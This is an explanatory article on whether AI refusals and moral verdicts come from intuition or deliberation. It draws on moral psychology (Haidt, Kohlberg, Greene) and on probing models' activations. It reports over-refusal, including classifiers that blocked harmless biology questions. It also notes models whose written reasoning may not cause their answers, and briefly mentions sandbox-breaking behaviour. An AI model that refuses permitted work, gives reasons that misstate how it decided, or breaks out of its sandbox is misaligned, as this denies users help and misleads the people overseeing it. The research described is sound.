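# Moral intuition and moral deliberation as sources of AI refusals and value judgments

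## What do intuition and deliberation mean for a person and for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train language models to work as chat assistants that answer questions and carry out tasks. They also train them to decline some requests, which is called refusal. A refusal on the grounds that helping would be wrong or dangerous expresses a moral verdict, a judgment that an act is right, wrong or permissible. Models also state moral verdicts directly, for instance when a user asks whether it is wrong to break a promise. Psychologists have long argued over how much people's moral verdicts come from intuition and how much from reasoning, and researchers now ask a similar question about models.

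In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) asked several models to teach someone how to commit identity theft and use stolen credit cards. If a model refuses, it may be because it met many similar requests in training, nearly all paired with a refusal, and the words "identity theft" and "stolen" set off the usual reply. Or it may have worked out that somebody would use the instructions and a stranger would lose money, and declined for that reason. The refusal reads the same either way, but the difference would show in other conversations, with a fraud investigator who uses the same words for a good purpose, or with a thief who avoids them.

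### Haidt's definitions

Much of the vocabulary for moral intuition and deliberation comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) set out the social intuitionist model, the claim that quick intuitions cause most moral judgments and that reasoning usually comes afterwards. Haidt's definitions of intuition and reasoning are useful whether or not that claim is right.

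Haidt defines a moral judgment as an evaluation of a person's actions or character as good or bad, measured against virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory. The definition is deliberately broad, so even eating cheeseburgers can count against someone morally in a health-conscious subculture.

Haidt defines moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment". The judgment comes with a sense of good or bad, of liking or disliking, and the person is not aware of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. Moral reasoning is the conscious activity of working over information about people to reach a moral judgment. By "conscious" Haidt means that the person does it intentionally and with effort, can control it and knows it is happening.

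Haidt holds that reasoning has steps and that at least a few of them must be conscious, so a person who weighs some of the evidence unconsciously can still be reasoning. Gut reactions and flashes of insight don't count as reasoning because they have only one step. Haidt also warns against treating the contrast as one between emotion and thought, because intuition and reasoning are both forms of cognition. They differ in speed, effort and how much of the process the person can observe, which in intuition is only the outcome.

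The definition of moral judgment fits refusals somewhat loosely. A model that refuses the identity-theft request evaluates a proposed act, or perhaps just the request, but hardly evaluates anyone's character. The standard it applies is partly a company's usage policy. Some refusals involve no moral judgment at all, such as when a model declines to summarise a file because it cannot open it.

### How a language model produces text

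Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token of the conversation so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer changes the numbers and mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for the word "cards" may come to represent something like "stolen credit cards, in a request for instructions". These intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and starts again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and produces one new token, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred passes. Because of the randomness, the model can refuse a request on one try and help with it on the next.

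A forward pass takes about the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one, though the amount grows with the length of the conversation. The model therefore cannot spend longer on a token because the choice is difficult. When a model writes "I can't help with that" and then gives its reasons, the written reasons cannot have caused the opening words, because they came later. They may still correctly describe what did cause them.

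An ordinary chat model starts its answer at once. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that it must therefore choose between refusing and complying before its first response token, because the first words already amount to "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can". This describes most refusals fairly well, but it is slightly too strong, since a model can begin to comply and then break off.

Developers train a reasoning model, by contrast, to write a chain of thought before it answers the user. In this text, the model works through the request. It still generates the text token by token, and each forward pass works as before, but the text can now include an intermediate conclusion, such as "this person may be a fraud investigator", that every later pass can build on. The refusal could form as the model begins the chain of thought, at any point along the chain, or as the model moves from the chain to the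 final answer.

### Which marks of intuition carry over

When a chat model refuses in its first words, it has written no reasoning steps beforehand, and it gives its verdict before any argument that a reader could check. In these two respects it resembles a person with a moral intuition. The other features on Haidt's list either don't apply well to a language model, or nobody knows whether they apply.

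Speed is the most misleading of them. Psychologists measure the quickness of a person's intuition in time, but the time a model takes depends on the hardware. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), an AI company's announcement of two new models, describes an optional fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Using this mode doesn't make a verdict more intuitive. We can instead count the tokens a model writes before its verdict, so "quick" for a model should mean "after few tokens" or "after none".

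Effort is also hard to compare between people and language models. People find reasoning tiring and avoid it when they are busy. A forward pass takes a model roughly the same amount of computation whatever the question, and it does not weaken the next pass. A longer chain of thought does use more computation, so in that sense a reasoning model puts more effort into some requests than others, but the extra computation is little evidence of strain.

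Haidt's definition of intuition includes a feeling of good or bad, and people dispute whether language models have such feelings. Something inside a model may mark a request as harmful and make refusal more likely, which would serve part of the function that the feeling serves in a person. Evidence about refusals will not show whether the model feels anything.

Awareness is harder to set aside because Haidt bases the whole distinction on it. In his account, a person is conscious of some of the steps in reasoning but none of the steps in intuition. For a model, the nearest substitute is whether the steps appear in writing. People can inspect written steps, and the model can use them in later passes, as a person can use a thought held in mind. But the substitute is imperfect, because a model can write steps that had no influence on its answer or leave out steps that did.

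These differences suggest definitions that do not depend on an inner life. Moral intuition is a verdict reached quickly, without steps the judge is aware of or writes down. Moral deliberation is reaching a verdict through explicit steps that could have led to a different one. The requirement that the steps could have changed the verdict is stricter than anything in Haidt's definition, and it excludes much text that looks like reasoning. For example, a model has not deliberated if its chain of thought would have ended in refusal whatever it contained.

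### Association, unwritten inference and written deliberation

Intuition defined this way covers two different processes in a model. One is a learned association, where certain words or types of request trigger a refusal because they went with refusals in training. The other is inference inside the forward pass, where the model combines several pieces of information to reach a verdict without writing out its reasoning.

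A user might ask for a cheerful quiz to send to one particular colleague, with questions about the colleague's first pet, childhood street and mother's maiden name. No word in the request is alarming. A model that declines in its first sentence might have connected two facts, that banks use such questions to confirm identity and that the quiz has a single target. A chat model would have to make that connection in its activations, since it has written nothing yet. Or the refusal might be an association learned from many warnings about such quizzes in training, with a subtler trigger than the word "stolen". The reply alone doesn't show which process produced it. The same is true of a refusal to advertise a mixture of bleach and ammonia as a cleaner, since neither chemical is alarming by itself.

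A reasoning model could handle the quiz by written deliberation. It might write out what the answers could be used for, whether the colleague has agreed to take part, and whether this could be an office party game, and then refuse or help. A reader can then at least see where the verdict might have gone the other way. Most real cases probably mix intuition and deliberation. A reasoning model still makes a forward pass for every token of its chain of thought, so associations and unwritten inferences influence each written step, including noticing that there is anything to think about.

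A fast verdict can be deeper than a slow one. Haidt quotes the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who described intuition as resting on "an implicit perception of the total problem". Something similar may be possible in a language model, since a forward pass runs through dozens of layers and can process the whole conversation at once. A long chain of thought, meanwhile, may only repeat stock phrases.

Researchers who study refusals also use the word "shallow" in a narrower sense. Yamaguchi and colleagues call the safety mechanisms of chat models shallow because earlier work found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In this sense, "shallow" describes where in the output the training has its effect, not how much computation went into choosing those tokens.

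### Refusals that come from a separate filter

Some refusals come from a classifier rather than from the model itself. A classifier is a smaller AI system that a developer can run alongside the model to sort requests and answers into allowed and blocked. When it blocks a request, the user may well conclude that the model refused.

Anthropic's Fable models are the clearest example from 2026. In June, Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

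Some of the blocked questions were plainly harmless. The day after the launch, "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though the same question soon got a normal answer. A classifier caused that block, not Fable's intuition or deliberation. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology queries at launch so that it could release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

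Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists training the model to decline dangerous requests as one defence and the classifiers as another. The company sets the classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and acknowledges that users experience it as the model refusing reasonable requests. These refusals result from a threshold that people at the company chose, but from the outside they look just like over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one.

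The filters have since become narrower. In August a revised biology classifier reduced handovers on biology questions by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, although questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5. Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. The classifiers still block penetration testing (trial attacks to find weak points in a system), exploit writing and most biology research tasks. Blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. Either model may also decline, so a request can be blocked by a filter and then refused by a second model before the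 user sees a reply.

The filter sometimes uses the model's own computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a design in which classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. Anthropic describes the first stage as a probe, a very simple classifier that reads Claude's activations. The system could then block a request based on something Claude had computed about it, even if Claude would have gone on to help. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones, so they may work this way too.

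This makes it hard to study a model's own verdicts through a public chat service. Someone with access to both Fable and Mythos could send them the same request, and if only Fable's reply was blocked, the filter would be the likely reason. Most outsiders don't have that access, but they can download an open model and run it without a filter. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four models, all of them open.

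## Do people reason before they reach a moral verdict, or after?

Psychologists have given different answers to this question for more than a century. Freud thought that unconscious motives drive people's judgments, which they then justify with respectable reasons. The behaviourists, who explained conduct by reward and punishment, thought that moral reasoning did nothing to produce moral behaviour. By the time Haidt published the social intuitionist model in 2001, most moral psychologists believed, largely because of Lawrence Kohlberg's work, that reasoning comes first.

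### Kohlberg's rationalism

Kohlberg interviewed children and adults about moral dilemmas. In the best known, Heinz must decide whether to break into a druggist's shop and steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg sorted people's arguments about such cases into six levels of increasing sophistication. Young children judge an act by its consequences for themselves, such as punishment. As they develop, they learn to see a situation from other people's positions, which leads them to argue in less self-centred ways.

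Kohlberg's theory is a form of rationalism, the view that people reach moral verdicts mainly by reasoning. On this view, feelings such as sympathy for Heinz's wife can serve as evidence, but people decide by reasoning. Kohlberg wrote that "the moral force in personality is cognitive", and he used "moral reasoning" to mean a conscious process that uses ordinary moral language. If rationalists are right, someone who looks for grounds to condemn Heinz and finds none will not condemn him.

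Much of the evidence for this view was that people's reasons match their verdicts. Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while those who thought it begins later generally did not. They concluded that factual beliefs shape moral verdicts. Haidt points out that the influence could run the other way, since someone with a gut feeling against abortion might come to believe that life begins at conception. Researchers cannot distinguish these two possibilities from an interview that collects verdicts and reasons together.

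In 1993 Haidt and two colleagues gave American and Brazilian participants stories about acts that were offensive but hurt nobody, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was harmed but still usually called the acts wrong. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with how much watching the act would bother them than with what they said about harm. This is only a correlation, but a rationalist who thinks people judge acts by looking for victims would not expect it.

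### The six links of the social intuitionist model

Haidt's model describes how verdicts and arguments pass between people. Suppose Ana tells Ben that Robert mistreated her. Ben disapproves of Robert at once (the intuitive judgment link). If somebody asks Ben why, he looks for arguments that support the verdict he already has (the post-hoc reasoning link). He may then put those arguments to another friend, Carla (the reasoned persuasion link). Haidt thinks that when such arguments work, they do so by changing how the listener feels about the case, and seldom by logic alone. Ben's verdict may also sway Carla without any argument, because she likes him (the social persuasion link).

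These four links are the core of Haidt's model. Two more cover what people can do alone. In the reasoned judgment link, Ben might reason his way to a different verdict and override his first reaction. In the private reflection link, he might imagine the quarrel from Robert's side and feel a new intuition that conflicts with the old one. He would then follow the stronger intuition or apply a rule to choose between them.

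Rationalists build their theories on these last two links. Haidt accepts that both exist but thinks people rarely use logic to override an intuition, and do so mainly when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. Even then, they may still hold the old intuition while stating a different judgment. He and the rationalists therefore disagree about how often private reasoning changes a verdict. Haidt is describing how people judge, not how they should, and he cites evidence that following moral intuitions in public policy and public health often leads to poor results.

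Haidt gives four reasons to doubt that reasoning usually causes moral verdicts. First, people evaluate almost everything automatically. They react to a pleasant or unpleasant word or face within a quarter of a second, and the impression they form of a stranger in five seconds nearly matches the one they form after long observation. Second, motives bias reasoning. When students with strong opinions on the death penalty were given evidence from both sides, they accepted what supported their view and looked for flaws in the rest. Haidt compares such a reasoner to a lawyer defending a client. Third, people make up explanations for their own behaviour and believe them. Fourth, moral conduct correlates more with moral emotion than with skill in moral reasoning. Patients with damage to a region of the frontal lobes behind the bridge of the nose know the moral rules and can discuss hypothetical dilemmas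 normally, but they respond little to disturbing pictures and make disastrous decisions in their own lives.

Most of this evidence is not about moral verdicts, so Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact. The evidence from the patients fits the model poorly. They had trouble acting, but if they could judge hypothetical dilemmas normally without the usual emotions, those emotions may not be necessary for a verdict.

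### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for Haidt's view is more direct and comes from a study that Haidt, Björklund and Murphy wrote up in 2000. They interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia. One of their stories was about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer asked whether this was OK and then argued against each reason a student gave for condemning it. If a student mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, the interviewer could point to the contraception or to the absence of any such harm in the story.

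At the start 20% of the students approved, and by the end 32% did, a difference of about four people. Many of the others admitted that they could not explain their verdict but still insisted that the act was wrong, which Haidt and his colleagues called moral dumbfounding. They argued that if the students' verdicts had depended on their reasons, they should have changed their verdicts when the reasons failed. Haidt thinks that a flash of revulsion caused the verdict and that the students looked for reasons afterwards.

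The argument works only if the students had really given up their reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted this in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that sex would leave the relationship unharmed (25) or have no bad consequences (20).

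Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their verdict. The students who disapproved picked an average of about two reasons from a list before the counterarguments, but only 0.3 afterwards. Fifteen of them chose a statement that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. By Haidt's signs they were dumbfounded, yet all 21 also said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the mismatch, most explained that they had felt under pressure or had assumed they must answer as if no harm had occurred, so they still held their reasons but had stopped mentioning them.

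Researchers also disagree about what counts as a reason. Haidt's group treated "it's just wrong to do that" as a sign of dumbfounding. Royzman and colleagues treat it as a clumsy statement of a moral rule, and they found that students who talked this way were more likely to say that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody suffers. A person who believes in a rule against incest has a reason to condemn Julie and Mark, even if the rule has no further justification.

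In their last study, Royzman and colleagues asked 53 students for a verdict on the story of the siblings Julie and Mark. Four weeks later they asked the same students whether they believed the act was harmless and whether harmless norm-breaking is wrong. Only 14 believed both that the siblings did no harm and that an act of this kind is wrong only if it does harm. Four of those 14 had condemned Julie and Mark. In follow-up interviews, one withdrew the verdict, one gave up the principle, and one explained that "not OK" had only meant that society disapproves. The fourth kept both the verdict and the principle and could not reconcile them. The researchers could not distinguish this rate of dumbfounding, one person in 53, from zero.

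### Having a reason and acting on it

The low rate depends partly on how the test defines a reason. A student who doubts that the story was harmless has a reason to condemn the siblings, but that doubt may not have produced the verdict. Royzman and colleagues concede that people often infer harm from wrongness, so some of their students may have condemned the siblings first and concluded afterwards that what they did would harm them.

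The main objection in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, is that people can endorse a reason that did not cause their judgment. In their example, a man turns down a swim with a friend because changing and drying off is too much effort. The friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the beach crowded, and the man replies, "Yeah exactly!" He endorses the second reason, but it did not cause his decision. McHugh and colleagues also note that Royzman's count before the follow-up interviews was 4 in 53, which differs from zero. The interviewers then confronted those four with their inconsistency, which is itself a form of the social pressure that Royzman and colleagues blame for the original result.

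McHugh and colleagues ran three online studies with the same story. Participants gave a verdict, wrote down their reason and read counterarguments. They then chose one of three answers: nothing was wrong, the act was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted the last answer as dumbfounding. They compared several rules for deciding who already had a reason and should be excluded. For each rule, the table shows how many of the remaining participants gave the dumbfounded answer.

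| Study | Everyone | Leaving out anyone who endorsed a harm or norm principle | Leaving out only those who endorsed a principle and had also written it down | Also requiring that people apply the harm principle to other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 of 110 | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 | not tested |
| Second | 21 of 111 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 61 | 10 of 73 |
| Third | 88 of 502 | 9 of 84 | 52 of 294 | 69 of 345 |

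In the largest study, about 11% still counted as dumbfounded even under Royzman's rule, the strictest. The same study suggests that endorsing a principle is weak evidence of having used it. Of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, 66 had endorsed a principle that should have led them to condemn it.

The extra requirement in the last column is less convincing. McHugh and colleagues asked whether boxing and contact sports are wrong, reasoning that anyone who condemns incest for the risk of harm should condemn these too. But someone could easily think that a rugby player accepts a known risk, while a brother and sister put their family at risk. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold narrower harm principles of this kind.

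People may also condemn Julie and Mark for the risk they took, even while accepting that the story ended well, just as they condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. Other psychologists tested this with a version in which the two were first cousins. Some participants read three ways the pair could have been harmed, such as the contraception failing, while others read three irrelevant ways the holiday could have gone differently. Those who read about the possible harms judged the act somewhat more wrong, at 5.0 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale. So thoughts of risk can make a verdict harsher, though this does not establish that they produced the verdict in the first place.

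### How well people know the causes of their verdicts

Asking people what led them to their verdict may not be much more informative than asking whether they endorse a reason. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot say what influenced them. They reviewed experiments in which the researchers had arranged what changed people's behaviour or opinions, and so could compare the known cause with the one people reported.

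In one of these experiments, by Bem and McConnell, students wrote essays against their own opinion. Those who believed they had chosen freely to do so tended to move towards the view they had argued for. Bem and McConnell then asked the students what they had thought a week earlier, when they had recorded their original opinion. Students in the comparison group remembered correctly. Those who had changed their minds reported that they had always held their new opinion, so they could hardly have explained why they had changed their minds.

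In another experiment, researchers gave participants a dummy pill and told them it would cause the same symptoms as electric shocks. These participants tolerated four times as much shock as people who had not taken the pill, apparently because they attributed their racing hearts to it. Only a quarter of them said they had thought of this. One of the others suggested that building radios as a teenager had got him used to shocks. But the interview answers are weak evidence because Nisbett and Wilson took them from unpublished data and described them only briefly.

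Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgments and behavior with general theories about what usually causes them. When asked why they enjoyed a party, for example, people think of the usual reasons for enjoying parties and pick one that fits. These explanations tend to be correct when the real cause was noticeable and plausible, but people still infer them much as an observer would. Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot observe, and a reanalysis of one of their studies found that participants had some access to the causes of their judgments. The claim that people have no such access has therefore held up less well than the weaker claim that their reports are unreliable.

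Haidt applies the idea to moral reasons. Young children may say that hitting is wrong "because she'll get punished". But they also say that hitting would be wrong even if nobody punished it, so they cannot be judging by that rule. Haidt suggests that they are repeating a reason they heard from adults.

### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not have caused their choice. In their first experiment, they showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but in three of 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and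 70% remained undetected after the experiment ended. Some participants explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness". *Magic on the Menu* describes a later version in which supermarket shoppers tasted two jams or teas from jars that opened at both ends, so that an experimenter could turn a jar over and offer the shopper the one they had rejected. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that a swap can also lead people to prefer the option they first turned down.

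People may not keep track of their taste in faces and jam because it matters too little to them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg therefore tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, including government surveillance of email and the sheltering of immigrants the state planned to deport.

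When participants turned the first page of the questionnaire over the back of the clipboard, a strip of paper bearing some of the statements stuck there with glue, exposing reversed versions underneath. A participant who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email would now find the same high score beside a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

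Participants noticed 47% of the reversals, either at once or when the experimenter asked about it later, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Those who noticed generally assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Those who missed a reversal often argued clearly for the opposite of their original view. Participants were more likely to notice when a strong opinion had been reversed, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral views in general noticed no more reversals than others, but politically active participants noticed more when the statements concerned current issues.

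Hall and colleagues show that people can argue coherently for a moral verdict they did not give. In those cases the argument cannot have caused the original rating, but that rating may still have had reasons behind it. Many of these issues have good arguments on both sides, and a person who trusts the written record of their answer may give the arguments for whichever side it shows. About half of the time, people compared what they read with what they believed and objected.

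### Greene's dual-process theory

Joshua Greene gives reasoning a larger role than Haidt does. His theory starts from two imaginary cases about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the stranger, although each act kills one person and saves five.

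Greene proposes that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off an automatic emotional reaction against the act, and that the thought of flipping a switch sets off a much weaker one. A slower, controlled process compares how many people would die. A person who approves of the push has to overcome the emotional reaction, while in the switch case there is little to overcome. He thinks the controlled process favours utilitarian verdicts, which choose whatever does the most good overall, and the automatic process favours deontological ones, which forbid certain acts even when they would do more good. Haidt expects people to reason privately to a verdict only rarely, whereas Greene thinks they may do so all the time.

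Kahane's *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* reviews the evidence for the theory before criticising it. In Greene's brain-imaging studies, regions associated with controlled thought were more active during dilemmas like the switch case than during dilemmas like the footbridge case. When people gave utilitarian answers to hard footbridge-type cases, one of those regions was more active, as was another region associated with conflict. Later researchers found that patients with the frontal damage Haidt describes give more utilitarian verdicts than other people, as expected if an emotional reaction normally holds such verdicts back.

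Greene and colleagues also gave people a second task while they judged, which should interfere with deliberation but not intuition. It slowed utilitarian verdicts and not deontological ones, as the theory predicts, but did not make utilitarian verdicts less common. The evidence from time pressure is similarly partial. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, a set of teaching notes, cites an experiment in which people in a hurry gave fewer utilitarian answers when the act would save few lives for each one lost. When it would save very many, they gave as many utilitarian answers as people with time to think.

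Other evidence comes from reflection tests, which are short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten cents comes to mind first. People who worked on puzzles like this before judging dilemmas gave more utilitarian verdicts.

### Does deliberation favour one kind of verdict?

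If Greene is right, people who end up favouring the greater good in a footbridge case should usually begin with the opposite answer and then correct it. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this by asking participants for two answers to each dilemma. Participants gave the first against a deadline while holding a visual pattern in memory, which left them little chance to deliberate. They then had time to think and answer again. Most people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given it the first time. Bago and De Neys concluded that people can have utilitarian intuitions as well as deontological ones. A deadline can't rule out all quick reasoning, but most of these participants do not seem to have needed the laborious correction that Greene describes.

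Kahane objects that Greene confused the content of a verdict with how people reach it. In the usual dilemmas, the utilitarian answer is also the one most people find counterintuitive. Signs of extra effort could therefore come from going against intuition, whether the verdict is utilitarian or deontological. To separate the two, Kahane and colleagues added dilemmas in which the deontological answer was counterintuitive, such as refusing to tell a lie that would prevent harm. They asked 18 people for their unreflective answers and called an answer intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it. They then scanned other participants' brains. People who refused to lie and people who agreed to push the stranger showed similar patterns of brain activity, although the first verdict is deontological and the second utilitarian.

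Kahane acknowledges that the study only weakly supports the idea that counterintuitive verdicts need deliberation, because those verdicts did not generally take longer or produce more activity in the classic brain regions for controlled thought. Greene and his colleagues replied with evidence that people who scored higher on a reflection test tended to give more utilitarian answers, even in one of Kahane's lying dilemmas. But they tested only that one lying dilemma, and their result does not explain why activity in those regions looked alike for intuitive and counterintuitive verdicts.

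Kahane also questions what reasoning leads people to a utilitarian verdict in the footbridge case. It takes little thought to see that five is more than one, and people who reject pushing see this too. Kahane suspects that most people who accept pushing weigh a duty to save lives against a duty not to kill and decide that the first is stronger in this case. Many deontologists would say they think this way too. Such weighing would also explain why people often say they would feel guilty about a utilitarian choice, which makes little sense if they regard their reluctance as a mere error.

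The usual dilemmas also make it hard to tell why people answer as they do. A person who rejects every proposed act seems to follow a rule against killing, but may just prefer to do nothing. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski used the CNI model to separate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. Their 48 dilemmas varied in whether acting would do more good than harm, and in whether a moral norm forbade the act or called for it. When a norm calls for an act, someone who respects norms will accept it, but someone who prefers inaction will still reject it.

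Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which researchers told some people to think about reasons for their answers and others to rely on intuition. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences in only one. The extra time people took did not account for the effect, and in the third experiment people who reflected on their intuitions instead of their reasons did not show it. Thinking about reasons made no detectable difference on the conventional measure, which sets utilitarian against deontological verdicts. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, reports that reflection is associated with greater sensitivity to both consequences and norms. This is hard to reconcile with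 Greene's claim that deliberation moves people towards utilitarian verdicts in particular. Deliberation may instead make people consider more of what is at stake.

### Cushman's two learning systems

Fiery Cushman (2013) also describes two processes, but distinguishes them by whether they assign value to actions or to outcomes. The first learns the value of an action directly from the rewards and punishments that followed similar actions in the past. Cushman calls it model-free because it chooses actions "without any knowledge of their actual consequences". The second, which is model-based, uses knowledge of how the world works to predict an action's outcome, and values the action for that outcome.

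A child who shoves other children makes them cry, angers people and gets punished, and in time shoving comes to seem bad in itself. That learned value still counts against pushing the stranger off the footbridge, even though pushing would save five people. Few people have learned to see flipping a switch as bad in itself, so the predicted outcome more easily decides the switch case. Cushman can therefore explain why the two cases feel different without opposing emotion to reason, since feelings may play a part in valuing both outcomes and actions.

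The distinction also doesn't match the one between intuition and deliberation. A person might foresee an outcome instantly and reach a verdict without being aware of the steps. That verdict would still be an intuition, much like an inference a language model makes without writing it out.

### What the two sides can agree on

The teaching notes on dual-process theory suggest a modest version of the theory that doesn't depend on Greene's claims about utilitarianism or Haidt's about social persuasion. In this version, people have at least two ways of reaching moral verdicts. These respond to different conditions and can disagree, and one requires less attention and memory than the other. Haidt, Greene, Kahane and Cushman could all accept this version.

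They would still disagree about how many everyday verdicts come from each process, and interviews are a poor way to settle it. Haidt complains that a stranger who challenges every answer forces people to reason more than they normally would. Royzman and colleagues found that the same kind of challenge makes people withdraw reasons they still believe. People who say they have no reason may have one that they can't put into words or that they think the interviewer has ruled out, so their answer does not prove that they judged without one.

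## What would show whether a model's verdict was intuitive or deliberated?

Psychologists can only roughly separate a person's first reaction from their considered view, for instance by asking for one hurried answer and one after thought, as Bago and De Neys did. Researchers with an open model can read its activations before it writes anything, run the same request many times, and rewrite its reasoning halfway through. They use such experiments to choose between three hypotheses about a given verdict.

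Under the early-verdict hypothesis, the model's verdict to refuse or help is fixed before it writes any reasoning, and the chain of thought justifies it after the fact. Under the reasoned-verdict hypothesis, the verdict is still open at the start, and the written reasoning determines it. Under the starting-point hypothesis, an early signal makes one verdict more likely, and the reasoning can confirm or override it.

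The same model may answer some questions intuitively and others by deliberation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answers to general-knowledge questions from its activations near the start of its reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, their predictions were close to chance at first and improved only as the reasoning went on.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for five kinds of test.

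| Test | Early verdict | Reasoned verdict | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the activations before reasoning starts | They predict the verdict almost perfectly | They predict it poorly | They predict it well, except where the reasoning overrides the first inclination |
| Hold the reasoning fixed, or replace it | The verdict stays the same whatever the reasoning | The verdict follows the reasoning | The verdict changes if the new reasoning is strong enough |
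| Turn reasoning off, or give it more room | The verdict stays the same | The verdict often changes | The verdict changes mainly in close cases |
| Change the facts or the wording | The model responds to the same changes with or without reasoning | Its response depends on what it works out in writing | Reasoning corrects some first responses |
| Compare stated reasons with measured causes | Removing a stated reason makes no difference | Removing a reason the verdict rests on changes the verdict | Reasons against the first inclination matter most |

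### Reading the verdict before the reasoning starts

Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's activations just before it begins to reason, to predict the answer it will give at the end. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small chat models told to reason step by step. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.99 for every model on questions about whether a social behaviour was acceptable, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles.

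Reasoning raised one model's accuracy on the logic puzzles from 65% to 90%, but never changed accuracy on the social questions by more than three points. The probes therefore did worst on the task where the models gained most from reasoning, as we should expect if the social verdicts came early and many of the logical ones came later.

A high score is still weaker evidence for an early verdict than it seems. The probe may be detecting something in the request that leads the reasoning to a predictable end, just as most people could predict that a model will condemn cruelty, however it reaches that verdict. The probe may also be detecting something that only tends to accompany the verdict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that actually responds to how common a word is. A probe for refusal might similarly respond to the word "stolen".

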